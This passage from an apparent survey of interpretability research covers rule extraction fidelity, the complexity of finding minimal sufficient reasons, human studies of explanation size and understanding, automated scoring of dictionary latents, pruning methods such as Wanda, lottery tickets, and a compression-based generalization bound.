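On gene promoters, the extracted tree is right more often than it agrees with the network. Each case has only two possible answers, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the tree is right, the case raises its accuracy but lowers its fidelity to the network. The figures imply that this happened on about 5.7% of cases, more than half of the network's errors.

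### Fidelity, accuracy and size since then

Recent extractors show a similar gap between the rules and the network. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules as a logic program. In one of its experiments, the network was 96.3% accurate, the extracted rules were 94% accurate, and a decision tree learned directly from the data was 84.4% accurate.

Higher fidelity usually requires more rules. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that a tree three levels deep agreed with a much larger model on 92.1% of new cases, and that deeper trees would agree more often but give more complicated rules. Perfect fidelity is possible for some models. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any collection of voting decision trees into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer. They also proved that it is NP-hard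 even to decide whether a given tree matches a given collection.

The same trade-off appears in rules for language models. Friedman and colleagues tested how well lists of word patterns predict when an attention latent in GPT-2 small is active. Longer lists identified more of the active cases. Latents in later layers needed longer lists, and even those described them less well. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the 100 texts that activated a latent most strongly with 100 that did not activate it at all.

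A rule can match a network closely and still predict real outcomes badly. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. It measured each fit by R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The formula matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. The network scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The large gap between the two linear formulas suggests that the network had a systematic error that a linear correction would have removed, so the case may be unusual.

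In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes and the tenth with the highest. A linear formula matched the network's predictions about equally well on the middle group and on the high-income homes. But it predicted actual prices less accurately than the network for the middle group and more accurately for the high-income homes, so its fidelity couldn't be used to decide which to trust.

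Fidelity also does not show how the model produces its outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines pretrained networks for tabular data, therefore adds a causal test. A rule must still match the model after the researchers disable the parts of the model that the rule does not mention. This test brings rule extraction closer to circuit research and makes it subject to the same disputes about ablation.

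### A vote of eleven

Suppose a network has 11 yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes when at least 6 of them are yes. A single unit can do this by giving every input a weight of 1 and comparing the sum with a threshold of 6, so 11 equal weights and a threshold are a complete description.

If-then rules take far more space. A rule for "yes" must guarantee a majority whatever the values of the inputs it leaves out, so it must require at least six particular inputs to be yes. A rule that covers a pattern with exactly six yeses must require those six, so it can't cover any other pattern with exactly six. There are 462 ways to choose six inputs from 11, so a complete set needs 462 rules of six conditions each, or 2,772 conditions.

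To determine whether at least six of 11 inputs are yes, a decision tree that tests one input at a time needs 924 leaves, 462 for each answer. If its branches can rejoin, 36 tests are enough, because only the running counts of yeses and noes matter. TREPAN could express the whole function as a single test. Craven and Shavlik had found that algorithms restricted to rules whose conditions are joined by "and" typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. For a network that counts votes, that restriction alone would explain the complexity.

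We can shorten the rules by ignoring some voters and taking the majority of the rest. If all 2,048 input patterns are equally likely, fidelity changes as follows:

| Voters consulted | Rules for "yes" | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 75.0% |
| 7 | 35 | 4 | 80.9% |
| 9 | 126 | 5 | 87.7% |
| 11 | 462 | 6 | 100% |

As with parity, the network looks complicated only because of the language the rules are written in. Something similar can happen in language models. Friedman and colleagues found a few latents in GPT-2 small that depend on whether one word pattern occurs more often than another, which is also a kind of vote.

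Other functions have short rules, but a single unit cannot compute them. One example is "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄", which takes two rules. The weights of x₁ and x₂ would have to sum to at least the threshold, and so would those of x₃ and x₄, so the four weights would total at least twice the threshold. But the weights of x₁ and x₃ would have to sum to less than the threshold, and so would those of x₂ and x₄, so the same four weights would also have to total less than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

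### Minimal reasons for one decision

Someone who wants to understand a single decision does not need all 462 rules. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses software to judge submissions. It rejects a paper for having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else the paper contains. Those two features are a sufficient reason. In general, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for a model's answer f(x) if

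$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z$$

Here the features in S keep their values from x, and all the others take their values from z.

If three voters all say yes, any two of them guarantee a majority, so there are three equally small reasons. If all 11 voters in the larger example say yes, there are 462 minimal reasons, each naming six voters and omitting five whose votes counted just as much. If exactly six say yes, those six are the only minimal reason, so a one-sided vote has more minimal reasons than a close one.

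Subset-minimal and cardinally minimal reasons can differ, as they can for circuits. Suppose one shareholder has three votes and four others have one each, and all vote yes on a motion that needs four votes. The large shareholder and any small one form a cardinally minimal reason, while the four small ones form a subset-minimal reason twice that size. Sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient, because a guarantee that holds for every value of a feature still holds when that feature is fixed. Greedy deletion therefore reaches a subset-minimal reason, which may not be the smallest.

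The difference can be large in practice. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studied models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which receives only one feature. This lets an algorithm rank the features by how far each could push the total towards a different answer. Dropping the least influential features first then gives a cardinally minimal reason. The table shows the average number of features in a reason when the other features could vary within a limited range around their actual values.

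| Dataset | Smallest reason | Greedy deletion, fixed order | Greedy deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 |

Finding the smallest reason was also faster on the first two datasets, but slower on the third. When the researchers checked 1,000 sampled values of each feature instead of proving the guarantee, the reasons became even shorter, averaging 2.7 features for credit and 3.0 for home-equity loans. But only 31% and 25% of them, respectively, were actually sufficient.

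### How hard the smallest reason is to find

The difficulty depends on the model. The table combines results from Barceló and colleagues with results on ensembles (groups of models that vote) from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* by Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025).

| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Finding a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum | polynomial time | polynomial time |
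| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees or of weighted sums | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For coNP-complete problems, no known method can rule out every counterexample in polynomial time. Theorists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, because it involves searching for a small set in addition to that check.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder for decision trees than for weighted sums. The path from a tree's first question to its answer is always a sufficient reason, but it may not be the smallest. For example, a tree could ask about x₁ and then about x₂ in both branches, although only x₂ affects the answer. Counting how many ways of filling in the missing features would give a "yes", however, is easy for trees and intractable for weighted sums. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their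 measure is the right definition of interpretability, and it does not directly test how well human readers understand a model.

Explaining an ensemble remains computationally hard even when its members are small. An ensemble of just two linear models is already hard to explain. For an ensemble of a few decision trees, several kinds of explanation are tractable, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree.

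For neural networks, researchers usually settle for subset-minimal reasons. They delete features greedily and use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to the deleted features alters the answer. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, made this faster by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original's output, so a reason sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the range is too wide to show whether a reason is sufficient, the algorithm separates some of the merged neurons.

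With a limit of 100 seconds per image, this method reduced the average reason for classifying a handwritten digit from 409 of the 784 pixels to 204, so a guaranteed reason may still contain about a quarter of the image. Two popular sampling-based methods gave truly sufficient reasons for at most 25% of the digits.

### Reasons that usually hold

One way to get shorter reasons is to require only that the answer stay the same with probability at least δ:

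$$\Pr_z\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta$$

Suppose all 11 voters said yes and every vote outside the reason is a coin flip. Fixing three yes votes preserves the result with probability 0.86, and fixing four preserves it with probability 0.94. If δ is 0.9, a reason needs four voters instead of six. There are still 330 possible groups of four. The probabilities would change if the voters tended to agree with one another.

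This relaxation makes the test non-monotone, so fixing more inputs can lower the probability that the result is preserved. Suppose six voters said yes and five said no, and every vote that isn't fixed is replaced by a fair coin flip. Fixing three of the yes votes preserves the majority result with probability 0.86, but also fixing one of the no votes lowers the probability to 0.77. Greedy deletion is therefore no longer guaranteed to find a subset-minimal reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding even a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees, although the strict version is easy for them.

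They prove that the test becomes monotone again for a global reason, which has to reach δ only on average over all inputs. Adding a feature can be misleading about a particular input but not on average. Greedy deletion then finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time, even for a neural network, as long as the average is over a fixed dataset. There can be many such reasons. For the 11 voters, with δ at 0.65 and every pattern equally likely, each of the 462 groups of five is one. When δ is 1, the only global reason contains all 11 voters, because each can be decisive.

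### Networks trained to give short reasons

Instead of searching for reasons afterwards, researchers can train a network to supply them. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) gave a network a second output that scores every input feature from 0 to 1. Features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. The network then runs again with all other features changed, and training minimises

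$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises a different answer on the second run, and the third, the sum of the scores, keeps reasons short. For images, an adversarial search picked harmful values for the other pixels within a small range. In the text results shown here, a placeholder replaced the other words.

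| Task | Share of input in the reason | Reasons that passed the test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Small photographs | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| Pairs of sentences | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |

The network produces these reasons almost instantly, but they are not always better than reasons found afterwards. On ImageNet, a sampling method applied to an ordinary network gave reasons that covered 20.3% of the image and passed the test 88.9% of the time. Raising ξ makes the reasons shorter and less reliable.

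Passing the test is also weaker than a proof. The same sampling method passed it on 97.5% of digits, but in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* a verifier confirmed only 25% of that method's reasons for digits. The networks were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

As with circuits, size depends heavily on the replacement values. For digits, the average reason covered 0.65% of the pixels (about five) when the others took random values, and 23.7% when the others were set to zero. A network that can classify a digit from five pixels may work quite differently from one with ordinary training. The choice of pixels might even encode the answer, which these measures would not detect.

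### Simple models in place of opaque ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many decisions a simple model would be just as accurate as an opaque one, so there is no need to use an opaque model and then explain it. A simple model is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman claimed that accuracy usually requires complexity. He also claimed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the second claim undermines the first, because a large and varied set of good models probably includes some simple ones.

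Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr developed this into a theory. Random noise in outcomes makes complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough, it includes every model within some distance of a good complicated one. If simple functions can also approximate complicated ones closely, at least one simple model lies within that distance and is therefore in the set.

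The argument therefore depends on noisy outcomes and a sufficiently flexible class of simple models. Rudin's examples are small decision trees and sums of one curve per feature, while a straight line is often too simple. Analysts also have to search hard for the best simple model. Breiman's 1984 tree algorithm chose one question at a time, whereas modern algorithms optimise the whole tree.

Some of the evidence comes from practice. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the simple model helped correct the data. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring, reported that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Craven and Shavlik's results offer some support too. Trees learned directly from the heart data were 71.0% accurate, or 74.6% when they could use "at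 least m of n" questions. The tree extracted from the network used the same kind of question and was 81.8% accurate, so the direct methods had missed a better tree.

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. This explanation fits image recognition better than language modelling, where the next word is often uncertain and large models still predict it best. The more important obstacle to simple language models may be that no known class of them comes close to the performance of large ones.

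Simple models can also be less accurate than larger ones on tabular data. In *ReasonX*, a tree limited to three levels was 80.2% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the larger model. A better search or a slightly larger tree might close that gap, but the theory does not guarantee this for any particular dataset.

The Rashomon effect also limits what we can learn about the world from a simple model. Two simple models may be equally accurate but rely on different features, so neither can be taken as the true account of what produced the data. Rudin agrees and recommends studying causes with other methods, such as comparing people who differ only in the factor of interest.

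Replacing a model does not explain the decisions it has already made. An applicant refused a loan by an opaque model needs the reason for that refusal, and an equally accurate scorecard might have approved the loan.

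## Whether people understand shorter explanations better

When researchers have tested explanations on people, shorter ones helped with some tasks and not with others. Craven and Shavlik used a decision tree's size as a proxy for how easily people would understand it, and researchers who count a circuit's components do much the same.

### Using an explanation and accepting it

These experiments variously measure how quickly people can use an explanation, whether they can predict the model's output from it, whether they notice the model's mistakes, how satisfied they are, and whether they believe what they read. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives definitions that help distinguish these measures. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable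 if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it.

The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is easy to apply but conflicts with what everyone knows about the weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is also easy to apply and fits experience, but hardly anyone would accept it as the explanation of a forecast.

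Correctly predicting a model's output is the best evidence that people understand the model, especially when they have to say how the output would change if an input changed. The speed of their answers measures effort. To notice a model's mistakes, people need to know about the world as well as the model. People can also be satisfied with an explanation, or believe it, without understanding what it explains. For example, a car owner might believe a neighbour who blames the battery without understanding why the car won't start.

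### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens. They chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule linked conditions such as rainy weather and a grumpy mood to foods such as dairy or vegetables. Participants had three tasks: working out a recommendation from the rules, checking someone else's recommendation, and saying whether changing one condition would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

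The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times conditions recurred, and the number of intermediate concepts. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, includes the intermediate concept "windy". One line defines it as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines can use "windy" in place of that phrase.

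| Change to the rules | Estimated effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds slower |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds slower |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds slower (not significant) |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds slower |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | 8 to 13 seconds faster |

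The ranges cover the two domains, meals and medicines, and the effects of extra lines and extra terms were statistically significant in only one of them. Going from two lines to ten added about nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. Some of that difference may come from the design, since readers could skip most of the extra lines but needed every concept to reach the answer.

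None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed people down instead of causing more errors. They recruited 900 people but kept only 367, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task. Satisfaction was mostly higher when people answered faster, but this may be partly because they were paid a flat fee and earned more per hour by finishing sooner.

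The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with equating compression and understanding. Naming a recurring phrase is a standard way to shorten a description, and Lage and colleagues had expected it to help. But each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so readers got little benefit from learning it. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for someone who already knows the three agencies. In terms of description length, those familiar names are part of the reader's background theory, unlike a newly invented name such as "windy".

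Layout also affects how easily people understand rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) compared ordinary lists of rules with a layout that gives each feature its own column. The columns take up more space, but people read the rules much faster in this layout and about as accurately.

Short directions can also be hard to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. This might be the shortest description of the route, but most drivers would rather have a list of turns.

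### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw how much each feature added to the price, and others saw only the model's estimate. The two models gave the same rounded estimates for all the ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

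People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting its estimates. In a pilot, their first guesses were close to estimates they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot. But in the first two experiments, people who saw all the features and weights of the eight-feature model predicted its estimates less well than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

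People could predict the simple model's estimates, but this did not help them use the model better. They followed its estimates no more closely than those of the eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by simply copying the estimates.

One apartment in the study had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, which was far too much. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The number of features made no clear difference to how much people corrected it.

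One possible reason is anchoring. Participants had just predicted the model's estimate, and those who saw its workings predicted a suitably high figure, which may have raised their own estimates. In the third experiment, people gave their own price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, which had no prediction step, so anchoring on that prediction cannot be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared again when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

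The study tested laypeople on one kind of model, and experts might do better. The researchers themselves had used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would overprice. So seeing the model's workings helps someone looking for failures, even if it distracts someone trying to price an apartment.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility, which they defined as acceptance. They generated 158 pairs of rules, each containing a short and a long rule that covered similar numbers of cases, and asked people online which rule in each pair was more plausible. In the mushroom data, for example, a one-condition rule classifies mushrooms with a foul smell as poisonous and covers 2,160 specimens. Another rule has five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, and covers 2,192 specimens, and neither rule has any exceptions.

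The table shows the rank correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. Positive values mean people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the values for cities and mushrooms differ significantly from zero. People therefore had no general preference for short rules, and for those two topics they leaned towards long ones.

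Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read that Linda was a politically active philosophy student. Most then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the description resemble Linda more, and people mistake resemblance for probability. A rule with more conditions may likewise give a fuller picture of a poisonous mushroom.

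Some readers may also misread "and" as "or". A party invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one of the two. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues admitted only people who passed test questions on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation fell to −0.03 for cities but was still 0.28 for mushrooms, so misreading cannot fully explain the mushroom result. The stricter quiz also excluded 44% of people for mushrooms, up from 13%, so the participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

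A third experiment added figures on how well each film rule worked. People preferred rules that were right in a larger share of cases, but they ignored how many cases the share was based on. One rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%), and a longer one about 29 of 55 (53%). With so few films, the longer rule's slightly higher share is very little evidence that it is better. Longer rules often fit a small number of cases very well, so ignoring the number of cases can favour them.

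Earlier studies reached different conclusions about model size, partly because they measured different things. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and others found in 2011 that people answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models. Also in 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students chose larger models for labour contracts, which they were expected to know about, and smaller ones for contact lenses. In 1993, Kononenko reported that doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

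Preferring rules that sound right is risky when the rules are meant to explain a network, because the network may use cues that no expert would. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that people who see a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

### Why people like fewer causes

Psychologists have found a clearer preference for simplicity when they ask about causes. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) measured simplicity by the number of causes an explanation invokes. In a typical task, an alien has two symptoms, and the participant decides whether one disease caused both or two diseases caused one each. People preferred the single disease until the pair was about four times as probable. For example, if the single disease affects one alien in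 100 and each of the other two independently affects one in five, then one alien in 25 has both of the others, and a typical participant would only just begin to favour the pair.

Lombrozo concludes that when people have no clear figures for how probable an explanation is, they use its simplicity to estimate the probability. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* fits this account. It found that simplicity had little or no effect, probably because the researchers had told participants how likely the causes were to occur together.

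Pacer and Lombrozo refined the measure in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017). Suppose someone is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms with one cause, while insomnia and a loss of appetite would explain them with two. If depression caused both the insomnia and the loss of appetite, that explanation would have three causes, but only the depression would be unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, not fewer causes in total. Chu and Tenenbaum show with a model that probability alone can account for this preference, since each unexplained cause adds another coincidence.

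This measure does not count intermediate steps. In the indirect object circuit, for example, each group of heads acts on the next. Counting heads makes the explanation score worse for every group, but readers who think like Pacer and Lombrozo's participants would not judge it worse for including the later groups.

People do not always prefer simpler explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports on 544 adults who compared simple and complex explanations. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects, but only modestly when a single effect needed both causes. The preference reversed with a third causal structure. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, describe a trade-off in which simple explanations are usually more probable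 before the data are considered, but complex ones often fit the data better.

People may also want an explanation to be sufficient. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* looks at cases where an effect occurs in one situation but not another. Participants preferred to cite all the factors that together produced the effect, not just the one that differed between the situations.

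These studies are about which explanations people like and believe. They do not test whether anyone can do more with an explanation that has fewer causes.

### Testing readers on dictionary features

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test for language models. It describes dictionary latents in a compact notation instead of ordinary sentences, which reduces the median description from 139 characters to 41. In the test, 24 AI experts read descriptions of 12 latents from GPT-2 small. For each latent, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the gap between the strongest activation on the three phrases and the activation on the near miss, so it measured whether people could predict the latent's behaviour.

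On nine of the 12 latents, people did as well or better with the short notation. For a latent that responds to "expected to" and similar phrases, the longer description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, and one participant wrongly concluded that the latent would ignore a sentence that merely mentioned the words. But a description can also be too short. For a latent that responds to days of the week inside full sentences, the notation was only "days of the week", and many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which hardly activated the latent. The longer description mentioned specific events and led people to write better phrases.

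This is evidence about understanding, but it covers only 12 latents, all chosen because both kinds of description were accurate. The short descriptions also used a different notation, so their advantage may come from precision as much as from brevity.

Other recent studies showed people a model's internal features but did not compare explanations of different sizes. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built an interface that predicts a chatbot's likely personality from its activations and shows it to the person designing the chatbot. The interface increased trust but did not change how people revised their designs. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 students try a tool for exploring dictionary latents, and *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had five doctoral students try another. Both studies mainly tested whether the tools were usable.

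Nobody seems to have given some people a small circuit and others a larger one for the same behaviour, then compared how well each group predicted the model.

### Language models in place of readers

Without experiments on people, researchers rely on circuit size and automated scores. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with automatic measures of explanation quality, and parsimony is one of the seven qualities they use to sort them. They still regard tests on people as the gold standard for judging whether explanations help them.

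The usual automated score for dictionaries uses a language model in place of a human reader. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a procedure in which the language model is given examples that activate a latent, writes a description, and then predicts which new passages will activate it. The score is based on how often its predictions are correct.

*C²R* (2026) checked this substitution with three human annotators, who each made 450 predictions about 30 latents. The language model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. The correlation between human and automated scores was lower, at 0.74, so one accounts for about 55% of the variation in the other. The latents came from dictionaries with five different values of L0, but the comparison was designed to validate the automated judge rather than to find which L0 suits human readers. In *From Input to Output*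 (2026), two of the researchers did the human evaluation themselves.

Even a perfect score would apply to only one latent at a time. A reader who understands every label in a circuit may still be unable to say what the circuit does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that circuit benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but hardly any test the explanation of what those components do.

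Researchers are now automating that step too. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features in a circuit, which used to take people a lot of time. *ADAG* (2026) also sorts related features into groups, called supernodes, and its main check was to reproduce an earlier human analysis of how a model names state capitals. Grouping leaves fewer items to look at, but each group is a new concept for the reader to learn, and new concepts slowed the participants in Lage and colleagues' study the most. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons into six groups for their own capitals example, and a study could easily test whether readers predict the model's behavior better from the six groups or from the 23 neurons.

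## Pruned networks and compression

Engineers usually prune weights from a network to save memory and time, but many people also expect the smaller network to be easier to understand. Some also expect it to do better on new data, because it has less capacity to fit noise in the training data. Researchers can test both expectations by comparing a network before and after pruning.

### Choosing which weights to remove

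Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, on the assumption that a small weight has a small effect. This assumption fails when a neuron's inputs differ greatly in size. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.2 on an input typically about 50, and a weight of 1 on an input typically about 0.5. The first weight contributes about 10 to the neuron's sum and the second about 0.5, yet magnitude pruning would remove the first weight before the second.

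Large language models often have such inputs, because a few of their activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a method called Wanda, which gives the weight from input j to output i the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Here ‖X_j‖₂ measures the overall size of input j on a sample of 128 passages of text. Wanda removes the same share of each output neuron's weights, lowest scores first, so no neuron loses nearly all of its inputs. It leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while an earlier method, SparseGPT, adjusts them to compensate for those removed. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks for two of Meta's LLaMA models with half their weights removed.

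| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 66.3% |

Half the weights of the larger model can therefore be removed with little loss on these tasks. At higher sparsity, adjusting the remaining weights matters more. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that when more than 60% of the weights in LLaMA-2-13B are removed, SparseGPT preserves performance better than magnitude pruning and activation-based methods.

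Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps, so the pruned network is part of the original. Like a circuit, though, it may work differently when run without the rest of the network.

### Recovering lost accuracy

Engineers often train a pruned network further. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) examines the two usual methods: finetuning on correct answers, and distillation, which trains the pruned network to reproduce the original network's outputs.

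Much of a pruned model's performance can come from the training that follows pruning. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a language model whose perplexity after pruning was 24,686, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among that many equally likely tokens. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it performed about as well as models that other methods had pruned by the same amount. Its surviving weights are weak evidence of how the original model worked, because so much of its performance had to be restored by retraining.

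Distillation keeps a pruned network's predictions closer to the original's than finetuning on labels does. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang removed 70% of the weights of an image classifier and used KL divergence to measure how far its predictions moved. The divergence was 0.72 after finetuning on labels and 0.15 after distillation. Finetuning the original without pruning it gave 0.75, so finetuning rather than pruning caused most of the shift.

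### Lottery tickets

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a large untrained network already contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could reach the same accuracy if someone trained it alone for about as long. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) outlines how they looked for one:

1. Give the network random weights, record them and train it.
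2. Remove the weights that are smallest after training.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their recorded starting values.
4. Train this sparse network by itself.

The procedure worked on small networks. For larger ones, later researchers had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values. The ticket was then a subnetwork of a partly trained network rather than an untrained one.

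*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) examines which properties of a ticket matter. Winning tickets did best overall, but in two of the image classifiers tested, the sparse network reached similar accuracy with new starting weights, or with its connections shuffled within each layer. The share of weights kept in each layer therefore seems to account for much of the benefit in those networks. In a small vision transformer, however, the original ticket had a clear advantage.

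In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) found that a trained sparse network could return to much the same solution if they preserved only the signs of its weights and the parameters of its normalisation layers.

A winning ticket shows that a sparse network can learn the task, but not that the trained dense network used only those connections, because the ticket is trained separately and may learn a different method.

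### A guarantee from a short code

Compression offers a more general reason to expect good predictions. Suppose a model makes few errors on n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the test examples. If someone had picked the model before seeing the examples, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε:

$$P(\text{test error} - \text{training error} > \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

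But training picks the model after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might return. We can arrange this by fixing a code for models in advance and allowing a model with a k-bit description a failure probability of δ2⁻ᵏ. If no description is the beginning of another, the numbers 2⁻ᵏ add up to at most one. The probability that any model breaks its limit is then at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ2⁻ᵏ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

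$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a model that takes 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.059. At a million bits the limit is 0.59, which is useless for a yes-or-no question because random guessing has an error rate of only 0.5.

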